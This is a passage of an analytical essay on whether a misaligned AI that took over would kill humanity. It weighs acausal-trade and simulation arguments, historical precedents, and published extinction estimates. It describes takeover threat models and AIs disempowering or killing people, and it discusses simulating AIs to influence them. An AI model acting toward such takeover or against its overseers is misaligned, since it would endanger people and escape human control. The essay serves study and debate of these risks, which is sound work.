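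Soares thinks an AI concerned with its own experiences would regard all this as a threat and ignore it, because agents that give in to threats attract more of them. Matolcsi says he is offering a reward, and would make sure that even an AI that failed was glad to have existed. But reducing an AI's chance of survival because it disobeyed is fairly close to a threat, so his defence is more convincing for the planets than for the survival odds.

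An AI might also not take the idea seriously. Plenty of shrewd people would never give up a real planet for a hypothetical one, and Matolcsi admits an AI might think the same way. It might consider so many other possible simulators, each wanting something different, that it ignores them all. Or it might want something no decent civilisation would give it.

The same reasoning suggests that people may already be living in a simulation, and Matolcsi believes they probably are. Redwood Research calls this possibility "a huge complication" and sets it aside.

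### Trading with civilisations nobody can reach

Matolcsi regards his scheme as a form of acausal trade. A civilisation that kept control of its AIs can't communicate with a world it will never reach, but it can predict what an AI there would do, by simulating it if necessary, and make paper clips in its own world if that AI would spare the people there. The AI can predict that some civilisations would do this. Each side acts on its prediction and gets something it values more than what it gave up.

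The trade suits outside parties who value each extra planet less the more planets they have, so they would give up several planets at home to save one Earth elsewhere. Matolcsi acknowledges that it is a bad deal for someone who values every planet equally.

The outside parties might be distant aliens or other versions of humanity. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so people would keep control in some branches.

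Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, argued that such reasons for cooperation are quite strong when sparing people takes so few resources. He said people would trade away much more than a billionth of a universe to survive. He also mentioned evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. An AI that reasoned this way might give a tiny weight to whatever mattered a lot to other civilisations, expecting them to do the same for it. Soares replied that this had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

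### Whether the payers are too few

In a 2022 essay, Soares argued that decision theory would not make an AI generous, because people can't buy half the universe by offering less than half in return, and they can't pay an AI out of resources it has given them. Matolcsi agrees with both points, but they don't affect his proposal, because he asks for only one planet and the payment comes from worlds where people never lost control.

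Soares's later objections do affect it. He points out that someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success may be unsure whether nearly all the branches starting from today will succeed or nearly all will fail. They need not think that a fifth will succeed. If nearly all fail, a branch might need as much luck to survive as 75 coin tosses all landing the right way, which is about one chance in 4 × 10²². If each surviving branch had 20 billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each and gave away everything, the offer would be worth about a twentieth of a star to each AI.

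Soares chose 75 tosses as roughly the point where the survivors could no longer buy a star. He guessed that branches containing the same people as ours would be rarer still. Matolcsi and Greenblatt answered that tiny quantum accidents determined whether Soares was born. If his work lowers the risk by even one part in ten billion, they argued, then changing one such accident changes the risk by that much, and survival can't be as rare as he says. If it doesn't, he might do more good by buying malaria nets.

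Soares agreed that changing accidents 50 years ago would very likely be enough to change the outcome, since much of today's population could then be different people. He was less sure about changes made today. But if only one branch in ten billion survived, each surviving branch would have to give up ten times everything it owned to make up for a loss of one billionth in every branch. The career argument gives only a minimum for the share of branches that survive, so the true share could be much higher. The argument refutes Soares's number but does not show that close relatives of our civilisation would have enough resources to make the trade.

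Branches that separated from ours earlier would include more survivors, but those survivors would have more lost worlds to rescue. Soares thinks that the people who care most about us in particular would almost all be dead, while survivors in more distant branches would have to divide their help among a great many lost worlds. Matolcsi replied that only the ratio of survivors to lost worlds matters.

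Greenblatt puts more hope in aliens. Through something like an insurance scheme, species that kept control of their AIs could compensate other AIs for sparing the species that lost control. He guesses that evolved species, rather than AIs that escaped them, control about half of all resources, and thinks the trade could work even if they controlled only a thousandth. They would then have to give up about a millionth of their resources to offset the AIs' loss of a billionth of theirs. Soares expects failures to be correlated, because a problem that defeats one species will often defeat others, and insurance works badly when most members claim at once.

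Nobody can check which estimate is right, because people can't observe other branches, have found no aliens, and know of only one civilisation, which hasn't yet built a superintelligence. At Greenblatt's guess of one half, outside parties could easily offer the rival enough to spare people, but at one in 10²² no offer would be large enough.

### What the payers would want

A civilisation with enough resources to give the rival a reason to spare people might choose not to. Soares suspects that one large flourishing universe is worth more than twice as much as two small ones, so surviving civilisations would do better to use their resources at home. Matolcsi answered that many people would gladly give up a few planets to save an Earth, and that they would not need anyone's permission. He added that people who warn parents about the deaths of their children should not refuse to use a billionth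 of the future to save those children.

Matolcsi worries that after a million safe years he might no longer see why he should give ten good planets to an AI, so he wants to commit himself now. One commenter compared this with a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi thought a child who vowed to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on action figures would probably keep his word. If the chance of humanity keeping its promise were only 50%, it would just have to promise twice as many planets. The argument also assumes that very rich descendants would honour such a promise, which nobody can test in advance.

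Outside parties that offered the AI something in exchange for sparing people would also have competitors. Soares imagines an AI elsewhere that wants staples and offers to make paper clips in exchange for them. If the AI that controlled the Earth could get more paper clips by turning the planet into staples than by leaving people alive, it would take that offer.

Those who wanted to help might not offer the AI anything. Habryka thinks they could much more easily recreate the Earth in their own universe. Soares similarly suggests that they might run "rescue simulations" to avoid having to negotiate. The original people would still die. If the recreated people had no real connection with them, humanity would be extinct by Greenblatt's definition as well as Soares's.

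Matolcsi proposes rewarding an AI for sparing people. It would get ten planets for leaving them alive and free, minus a deduction for each person it killed during the takeover. It would get only two if it killed them but ran their uploaded minds, or if it left only a remnant alive. These terms would give an AI more reason to avoid wiping out humanity than to avoid mass killing, and he agrees that they would do little to restrain an AI that needed to kill to win.

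### Why Soares takes no comfort from it

Soares has since dropped one of his objections. He had argued that civilisations trying to reward AIs for sparing people couldn't tell which lost worlds had really existed, and would waste most of their rewards on AIs that nobody had built. Matolcsi proposed a bet, and while they were working out the terms, he convinced Soares that a civilisation could stay hidden, wait for a real species in its region to build a dangerous AI, and see what the AI did.

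Soares thinks the aliens then have no need to hide. They could introduce themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star and give the makers another, instead of secretly promising the AI two stars if it gave up one for its makers. Either way, the AI would gain one star and its makers would have one. In his view, the scheme amounts to selling people to aliens. Matolcsi would still run simulations, to influence an AI that found no aliens within reach.

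Soares now accepts that a meaningful share of buyers might be keeping their side of a bargain. He expects many others to buy people on a whim, and some buyers to alter them to suit their own tastes, so he thinks that if people got a future this way, it would more likely be strange than good. His main advice is still to expect "oblivion" after a takeover.

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he had already granted that restoration by aliens and rescue simulations were plausible, but he saw no need to mention them whenever he warned that people would die. He noted that many people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers without bringing it up. A commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so telling them that death is nearly certain would mislead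 them if it isn't.

The commenter is right that people would not be extinct if the AI spared them as part of a trade, so anyone estimating the chance of extinction has to allow for that possibility. But it gives people little reason to worry less about takeover. Habryka points out that acausal trade can only multiply whatever success civilisations have in keeping control of their AIs, so if none of them succeeded, there would be nobody to offer the AI a trade.

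## What past meetings of unequal rivals show

Nobody can test an argument about payments from distant civilisations, so both sides also appeal to cases in which a more capable party met a weaker one. Bostrom compared humanity's future with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. Gorillas are endangered but alive, so the comparison supports loss of control better than extinction, although people have driven other species extinct.

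### Neanderthals and other early humans

Neanderthals are the closest to an equal that our species has met. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after sharing Europe and western Asia with modern humans for several thousand years. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) sorts the proposed causes, more than one of which could be true, into four groups: small, isolated populations that died out through inbreeding and bad luck; a changing climate or new diseases; competition for food and space; and absorption through interbreeding.

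One model of how Neanderthals could have been absorbed assumes that small groups of modern humans kept joining their communities, with no advantage on either side and no fighting. If modern humans were far more numerous, this alone could replace nearly all Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years.

DNA from some of the last Neanderthals fits this explanation poorly. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) looked for long stretches of modern human DNA in ten of them but found only a few stretches, all too short to come from recent ancestors. All 13 known genomes of modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago contain Neanderthal DNA. One possible reason for the difference is that children of mixed couples mostly grew up among modern humans. People outside sub-Saharan Africa still get about 2% of their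 DNA from Neanderthals. But simulations in *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the two groups seldom interbred successfully, so absorption probably explains only a small part of the disappearance.

Inbreeding also looks like a weaker explanation than it once did, because Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no build-up of harmful mutations over time. But Neanderthals were scarce, with estimates in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* ranging from 5,000 to 150,000 people in total. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) report that most of the last Neanderthals in Europe came from a single maternal line, which began to branch about 65,000 years ago after an earlier contraction.

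*Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* notes that claims of direct fighting between modern humans and Neanderthals are unsubstantiated. Still, two species that live in the same way in the same place may be unable to coexist. The evidence doesn't establish a single cause for the Neanderthals' disappearance, but competition with a larger population is plausible and wouldn't have required a war. The Neanderthals were destroyed as a people, though modern humans absorbed them to a small extent.

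Two other kinds of human, the Denisovans of Asia and the small *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia, also vanished around the time our species spread. Denisovans left some DNA in the people of Oceania, but neither group survives as a separate population, and nor do the Neanderthals. However, eight billion people would be much less likely to die out by chance than a few thousand Neanderthals.

### Large animals after people arrived

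Of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammal that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survived to the year 1000. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, argue that people were the main cause. The losses came at different times on different continents, the largest animals tended to disappear after people arrived or became more numerous, and small animals were barely affected. Scientists have long argued over how much climate contributed, as *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* describes, but the pattern fits hunting better than a changing climate, which would not obviously single out large animals.

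If hunters drove mammoths extinct, they need not have hated them or wanted them gone. Mammoths were useful to them mainly as meat. A band that spared a mammoth left it for the next band, much as an AI that paused in a race would leave resources to its competitor. Large animals also breed slowly, so even modest hunting could wipe them out over many generations.

Some of the surviving species have become much more numerous since the early 1960s. European bison have increased more than 160-fold and wolves in Europe about 19-fold, which Svenning and colleagues attribute to greater tolerance. This supports Christiano's view that a rich society will spare weaker creatures when doing so takes few resources. But mammoths died out thousands of years before this tolerance developed, and about 47% of living mammal species weighing ten kilograms or more are still threatened. A rival might likewise become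 generous only after its expansion had killed everyone.

### The conquest of the Americas

Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined published estimates and concluded that about 60 million people lived in the Americas in 1492. Their article in The World, *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019), explains that earlier figures varied because some scholars undercounted by relying on colonial records from after the epidemics, while others overcounted by making generous assumptions about death rates. Pruitt (2019), summarising the study, puts the deaths at about 56 million, or around 90% of the population.

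Historians agree that disease killed a great many Indigenous people in the Americas, but they disagree about why it was so deadly. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes two explanations. The more widely accepted one is that Indigenous people had little inherited resistance to European diseases. The other treats disease as one cause among several, along with war, killings, poor sanitation and falling birth rates. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* also reports little consensus about why contact led to such deadly epidemics in the Amazon. The effects of forced labour are hard to separate from those of disease, because exhausted and hungry people die more easily of infections.

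The Spanish had reason to regret many of these deaths, since they wanted workers for their mines and farms. But in the Caribbean they responded by importing enslaved Africans. Their need for labour gave them a reason to keep some workers alive, but not to preserve any particular people.

Bargaining helped some people more than others. The city-state of Tlaxcala allied with Hernán Cortés against the Aztecs and won privileges from the Spanish crown, but epidemics still killed most of its population over the next century. Across the Americas, the survivors came under foreign rule, and many had children with the newcomers. If a takeover killed the same share of people today, about 800 million would survive.

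### Horses and cattle

Soares cites the collapse in horse numbers after the car's arrival as a warning about what happens to creatures that are no longer useful. The United States had roughly 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960, a fall of nearly 90%. That is about as steep as the fall in the Indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, though the horses' decline came partly from owners breeding fewer foals.

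Horses did not die out, however, and their numbers in the United States have since recovered to around seven million. People keep most of them for riding, sport and company. People cared enough about horses to preserve the species after its work had lost most of its value, but not enough to save most of the animals. The remaining horses are property, and their owners decide whether they breed.

Cattle survive in enormous numbers because they remain useful to people. The Indian aurochs survived only as domestic cattle. One estimate in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* puts the combined mass of people, livestock and wild mammals today at about 4.5 times that of large wild mammals before the prehistoric extinctions, though the prehistoric figure is very uncertain. But farmers have changed cattle by breeding and kill most of them young. If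 a rival kept people on similar terms, humanity would avoid extinction but little other harm.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tried to turn precedents like these into numbers. A reference class is a set of past events similar enough to a new one to give a starting estimate of its probability. He used six, and estimated how often each kind of event leads to extinction or what share of resources the newcomer ends up controlling. These are his weighted averages for the first fifty years:

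| Class of event | Extinction | Share of control |
|---|---|---|
| A much more intelligent species appears | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| A recognised threat to human survival, such as an asteroid | 0.005% | no estimate |
| Governments and companies gain power over individuals | no estimate | 20% |
| A major or threatening invention | 3.9% | 14% |
| Existing AI systems cause harm or take over work | 0.07% | 31% |
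| A product has a serious defect | 2.3% | no estimate |

Some of these are loose substitutes for what he wanted to measure. For inventions, "control" is the chance that the invention transforms society. No invention has ever killed everyone, so he had to assume a starting probability and lower it for each one that people survived. After *n* harmless inventions, his method gives:

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

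Seven inventions would give about 6%, and eighty about 0.6%, so a great deal depends on how many past inventions count as threatening.

He gave the most weight to the species class and the second most to recognised threats. Combining everything, he put the probability of human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages of 0.03% to 4% depending on the method. He put the expected share of people's current resources that AI would control between 5% and 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. He concluded that this expected share is far higher than the probability of extinction.

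The fifty-year figure of 26% appears to be a mistake. It is a geometric mean, which very small estimates pull down sharply, and the same method gives only 3.3% for AI's eventual control. None of the class averages behind the fifty-year figure is higher than its long-run counterpart, so with the same weights the fifty-year mean could not be above 3.3%. The conclusion still holds, because by the ordinary average, expected control is about four times the probability of extinction (16% against 4%).

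But the gap comes mostly from governments, companies and the spread of automation, which seldom threaten to kill everyone, and not from the species class, where extinction is slightly the more likely of the two. The control figure is also a share, while the extinction figure is a probability, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the probability of extinction given takeover. Freitas-Groff's "takeover" includes AIs that do what people want with the resources. When a reader asked about this, he guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of the future.

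His species figure is also low for a rival as capable as humanity. About half of the species of large animals died out after people arrived, but he averaged this with lower figures. He got some of those by dividing by the eight species of great ape or the 450 species of primate, reasoning that the others are intelligent too and have not caused extinctions. Carlsmith similarly points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled whether mice survive. Averaging is a fair way to estimate what an unknown intelligence might do, but if the rival is at least humanity's equal, humanity's record is more relevant than that of gorillas.

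Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic, warns that it depends on many subjective choices, and offers it only as a starting point. His own probabilities are higher than those the exercise produced.

One reader suggested that people facing AI would be more like Neanderthals than mammoths, because they would compete with it more directly. Freitas-Groff replied that our species may have caused the extinction of about one of the roughly 18 other human species, a rate close to his existing estimate. However, most of those species died out long before ours spread. None of the rest survive today, though our species may not have caused every extinction.

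Another reader worried that the numbers would create a false sense of security, because an AI might do things no animal has done, such as remove the oxygen from the air to keep its machines from rusting. A third expected AIs to be kinder than people and imagined them persuading humanity to have fewer children in a world of plenty. At one child per couple, the population would still be about eight million after 300 years.

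### Where the comparisons fail

Some human conquerors cared about the people they conquered, but an AI might not. The Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas campaigned against the abuse of Indigenous people, and in 1542 the crown passed laws to limit it, though colonists resisted and officials enforced them poorly. Conquerors also needed breathable air, farmland and a tolerable climate, so they could not ruin these for others without harming themselves, whereas machines could operate without them.

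Other differences favour people. Mammoths could not negotiate, threaten retaliation or understand what was happening to them. They also had no part in making the hunters, whereas people build AIs, choose what to train them on and can test them before giving them power. Freitas-Groff mentions this as a reason his species figures might be too high, though he leans towards thinking they are too low. The advantage depends on how well people use it, and no earlier case shows what happens when the weaker party designs the stronger one.

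Precedent therefore supports takeover much more strongly than extinction. The weaker party lost control in nearly every case, but it often survived when it belonged to the conqueror's own species, did useful work or inspired affection. A rival that had no use for people and no feeling for them would resemble the hunters more than the conquistadors. Humanity's own record includes the loss of 81% of the largest plant-eating mammals, but a projection that Freitas-Groff uses has only about 16% of all mammal species dying out within a century. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction given takeover at 25%, and Levin's figures allow at most 78%. Both estimates fall between 16% and 81%.

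## Published estimates and what hangs on the difference

Greenblatt and Levin are unusual in estimating how likely extinction would be after a takeover. Most published figures give the overall chance that AI causes extinction, or the chance of either extinction or permanent loss of control. People often quote all of these as if they measured the same thing.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts writes in its *FAQ* that she has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The third, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences. The best-known question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk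 Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

A researcher who expected AIs to take over but keep everyone alive could give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die, so these answers don't show how likely the researchers thought extinction was. Yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the mean answer to a similar question, 14.4%, as the risk of extinction within 100 years.

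The wording also changes the answers. According to IFLScience, between 41% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave these outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on which version of the question they saw. When respondents had to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, 38% put at least 10% on the extremely bad ones.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the main question. The median had doubled in a year while the mean had risen by only two points, possibly in part because people answer in round numbers. Across all versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have dropped below 10% if a couple of dozen of those had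 chosen 5%.

The same researchers' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. On average, they thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. Since their forecasts shifted by 56 years between two such similar questions, their views about extinction are probably imprecise too.

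AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about one person in ten replied. The survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts looked for names. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. Their skill at building AI systems doesn't necessarily make them good at judging what a superintelligence would do with people.

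Estimates can depend even more on who answers than on how the question is worded. When people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on AI risk answered an adapted version of the 2023 question, their median was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a figure of about 10% when asked the question, but cautions that the models are probably repeating published polls.

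### AI safety leaders

In February 2026, organisers surveyed attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival. They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median estimate for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave at least 70%.

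The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war, pandemics and anything else that might end or permanently disempower humanity. This makes them hard to compare with the AI Impacts results, even though both combine extinction with disempowerment.

Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility and might not be bad. Another would not call a future disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it, even if humans as they exist today were no longer around.

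The meeting attracted people who already took these risks seriously. One critic thought the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk, and that the organisers had amplified views that were already prominent. The survey is useful evidence of what that group believes, but its median can't be taken as the view of experts in general.

### Forecasting tournaments

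The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which published its results in 2023, asked about extinction separately. It brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives their median estimates for AI:

| | AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | AI causes human extinction |
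|---|---|---|
| Experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2% | 0.4% |

The experts thought extinction was about seven times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups thought it much less likely than a smaller catastrophe. Dividing the second column by the first gives a rough chance of 25% for the experts and 20% for the superforecasters that such a catastrophe would go on to kill everyone.

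These ratios are close to Greenblatt's 25% for extinction given takeover, but they are conditional on a catastrophe rather than a takeover. A terrorist who used AI to make a virus could kill a tenth of humanity without any AI taking over, and a takeover that killed no one would not count as a catastrophe. Dividing one group median by another also doesn't give the median of the individual ratios. Individual estimates of AI extinction by 2100 varied widely, with the middle 90% running from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

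The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* in 2026. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of Bloomberg's reporting, its panel estimated the chance of AI killing at least 10% of the world's population. A death toll that high could still leave as many as seven billion people alive, so the panel's estimate can't be used to update the tournament's extinction figures.

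Other surveys count much smaller harms as catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years. The examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths, about one person in 8,000 worldwide, or $100 billion in losses.

### Christiano's numbers

Paul Christiano published a set of estimates in 2023 because people kept misunderstanding the single figures he gave in interviews. They fit together like this:

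| | Most people die | Most people live |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs take over** | 11% | 11% |
| **No takeover, but humanity irreversibly damages its future** | 9% | 15% |

The four cells add up to 46%, his probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The bottom right cell includes permanent dictatorships and unwise commitments that people can't undo. His probability that most people die is 20% overall and 50% if AIs take over.

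Christiano used "most" to mean more than half, so none of these is an estimate of extinction. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his 46% among estimates of extinction risk, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50% for human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. Readers of either list would think he gave extinction more than twice the probability he actually gave to most people dying.

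He also warned readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might give 33% one day and 66% another. A commenter who had independently reached similar numbers saw the agreement as a sign that such numbers contain little information.

### Hubinger's ten percent

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to MyJoyOnline, he considered the risk from existing models low but worried about systems that might soon be able to improve themselves.

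Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction, so it is a stronger claim than most of the figures people compared it with. His colleague Samuel Marks also backed Coxon, but spoke of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence without better alignment, and said "most people could die" if that happened. Semafor reported his statement under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

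The time frame also shrank as the story spread. In a summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), "within the next decade" became "this decade", which would leave little more than four years. If the risk were spread evenly, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030.

Many people dismissed Hubinger's post as a communications blunder or as fear marketing before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The writer Cal Newport found the support from current employees more shocking than the resignation. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody knew how to estimate it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence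 Could Kill Humans*. LeCun still thought AI doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Other people from the industry gave higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Irving spoke in an interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research, which admits that it found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part.

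Hubinger doesn't say in his post how likely he thinks a takeover is. He would have to put it above 40% if he accepted Greenblatt's 25% for extinction given takeover and ignored other routes to extinction, but he would need only 11% if he thought a takeover would kill everyone nine times out of ten. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers who proposed making deals with misaligned AIs, has put takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. Combining his 35% with Greenblatt's 25% gives about a 9% chance of extinction. Some of that 9% covers extinction after the ten years, because Greenblatt expects most deaths within a few years of a takeover but thinks full extinction might take much longer.

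### The estimates side by side

| Who gave the estimate | Extinction overall | Extinction or disempowerment | Extinction given takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts (2023) | 3% by 2100 | | |
| Tournament superforecasters (2023) | 0.4% by 2100 | | |
| Hubinger (2026) | over 10% within ten years | | |
| Irving (2026) | about 50%, no date | | |
| AI researchers (asked in 2023) | | median 5%, mean 16%, no date | |
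| AI researchers (asked in 2024) | | median 10%, mean 18%, no date | |
| AI safety leaders (2026) | | median 25%, mean 34%, by 2100, any cause | |
| Greenblatt (2025) | | | 25% within 300 years |
| Levin (2026) | | | at most 78% |

The tournament figures are medians. Only the last column directly estimates how dangerous a victorious rival would be, and each figure in it comes from one person. No survey or tournament in the table includes a question about extinction given takeover. The two AI Impacts rows are the easiest to compare with each other because the wording was the same and the researchers came from similar groups.

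The public also distinguishes between losing control and dying. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would escape human control and 53% thought the same of AI destroying humanity. These figures are shares of people rather than probabilities, so they can't go in the table. Respondents could also mean different probabilities by "somewhat likely", such as 20% or 60%.

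### Whether the difference should change what people do

Greenblatt thinks it hardly matters to most decisions whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90%, or whether it would cause extinction 10% of the time or 90%. He reasons that even if everyone survived, people would lose power for good, and the future would probably be much worse. Soares agrees that the main loss is the future, and wrote that whether AIs spare people "doesn't much matter" in comparison. Christiano thinks the chance that everyone literally dies matters, but doesn't much affect his choice of what to work on.

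Their view depends on how much survival without power is worth. Let a future under human control be worth 1 and extinction 0. Let *v* be the value of surviving without power, and let *e* be the probability of extinction given takeover. Preventing a takeover that would otherwise have happened then gains:

1 − (1 − *e*)*v*

| Value of surviving without power (*v*) | Gain if extinction is 10% likely | Gain if extinction is 90% likely |
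|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Greenblatt and Soares are close to the top row, because they think nearly everything of value lies in what humanity could do with billions of galaxies. Someone in the middle row would still find preventing a takeover well worth the effort, whichever probability is right. The difference becomes large for someone in the bottom row, who cares only about whether people live.

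The difference could also affect whether people should work on making a takeover less deadly. Suppose that *v* is 0.5, *e* is 25% and the chance of takeover is Christiano's 22%. Cutting the chance of takeover by one percentage point then does nearly six times as much good as cutting *e* by one point (0.625 against 0.11). Cutting *e* by a point would have to be nearly six times as easy to be the better choice. That supports Greenblatt's view of priorities, unless some ways of reducing deaths are very easy.

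But the difference can matter a great deal when people decide whether to build such an AI at all. In December 2025, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum polled others on what they meant by "doom". About 80% of the 21 who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. The pollster did, and gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe with mass deaths and a 60% chance of disempowerment without one. The chance of doom was then about 75% by the pollster's definition and 15% by the majority's.

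The author would have accepted almost an 80% chance of doom in exchange for artificial general intelligence, though with a pause before anyone built a superintelligence. The author reasoned that most of this "doom" would be fairly mild, and that AIs in charge might still cure ageing and end poverty. The median respondent would refuse at a 1% chance, though only five to seven people answered the question. A critic who expected powerless people to end up dead compared accepting such odds to choosing what share of humanity to kill. The author and the critic disagree about whether to build the AI largely because they disagree about whether people would survive losing control.

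### Telling people that everyone will die

Most people are probably nearer the bottom row of the table than Soares is. The commenter who warned Soares against misleading people about their chances of dying also thought someone mainly worried about losing the galaxies might find it convenient to talk about death, because death frightens people more. The commenter compared this to a climate activist falsely claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone.

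Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He agreed that he shouldn't say humanity would die if he meant that it would survive in the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He expects people to die, so he is being honest when he says they will. Someone who shared Greenblatt's estimates would be dishonest to say so, because those estimates imply a three-in-four chance that a takeover would leave survivors. Soares also counts some outcomes as death that others wouldn't, and listeners won't know that unless he explains it.

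Someone who wants to know whether their own family would die needs the expected share of people killed, rather than the probability of extinction. Greenblatt puts that share at about 50% given takeover, and Levin at about 89%. A person who accepted Greenblatt's estimate could honestly tell an audience that each of them would have about an even chance of dying in a takeover, which would be enough to alarm most people.

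### Whether survival without power would last

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose power without any AI seizing it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes their view that the danger may come from several parts of society interacting, "each individually moving away from human influence and control". Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to serve people. That reason weakens as AIs take over these roles. For example, a government that raised most of its money from AI companies would have less to lose by ignoring its voters, who would then find it harder to get the companies regulated.

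Greenblatt's 25% estimate excludes cases where people hand over power by agreement. But the same process could also threaten people who had survived a takeover because the AIs still needed them.

A small yearly risk of extinction can make extinction likely over a long period. If a powerless humanity had a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, it would have a 74% chance of surviving 300 years, the period Greenblatt's estimate covers. Its chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about one in 22,000. Humanity could survive indefinitely only if the yearly risk kept falling towards zero.

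Christiano thinks the world is reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover, because nothing outside the world would push events back on course. The critic of the forum poll went further, arguing that survival without power was unstable because people who are powerless, useless and in the way end up dead. The poll's author pointed to people's slight kindness to many other species. In a later post, the author mentioned Carl Shulman's analogy of someone who really cares about a powerless person and keeps carrying out that person's wishes, but wondered whether this could last for billions of years.

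Humanity might survive an AI takeover in the long term if the AI cared about people for their own sake and protected that goal from change. Such an AI could also protect people from pandemics and asteroids better than they ever protected themselves. People who survived only because killing them was too much trouble would have no such protection, and would probably die out once killing them became easy. So why an AI spares people matters more to their long-term survival than whether it spares them at first.

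### Survival worse than death

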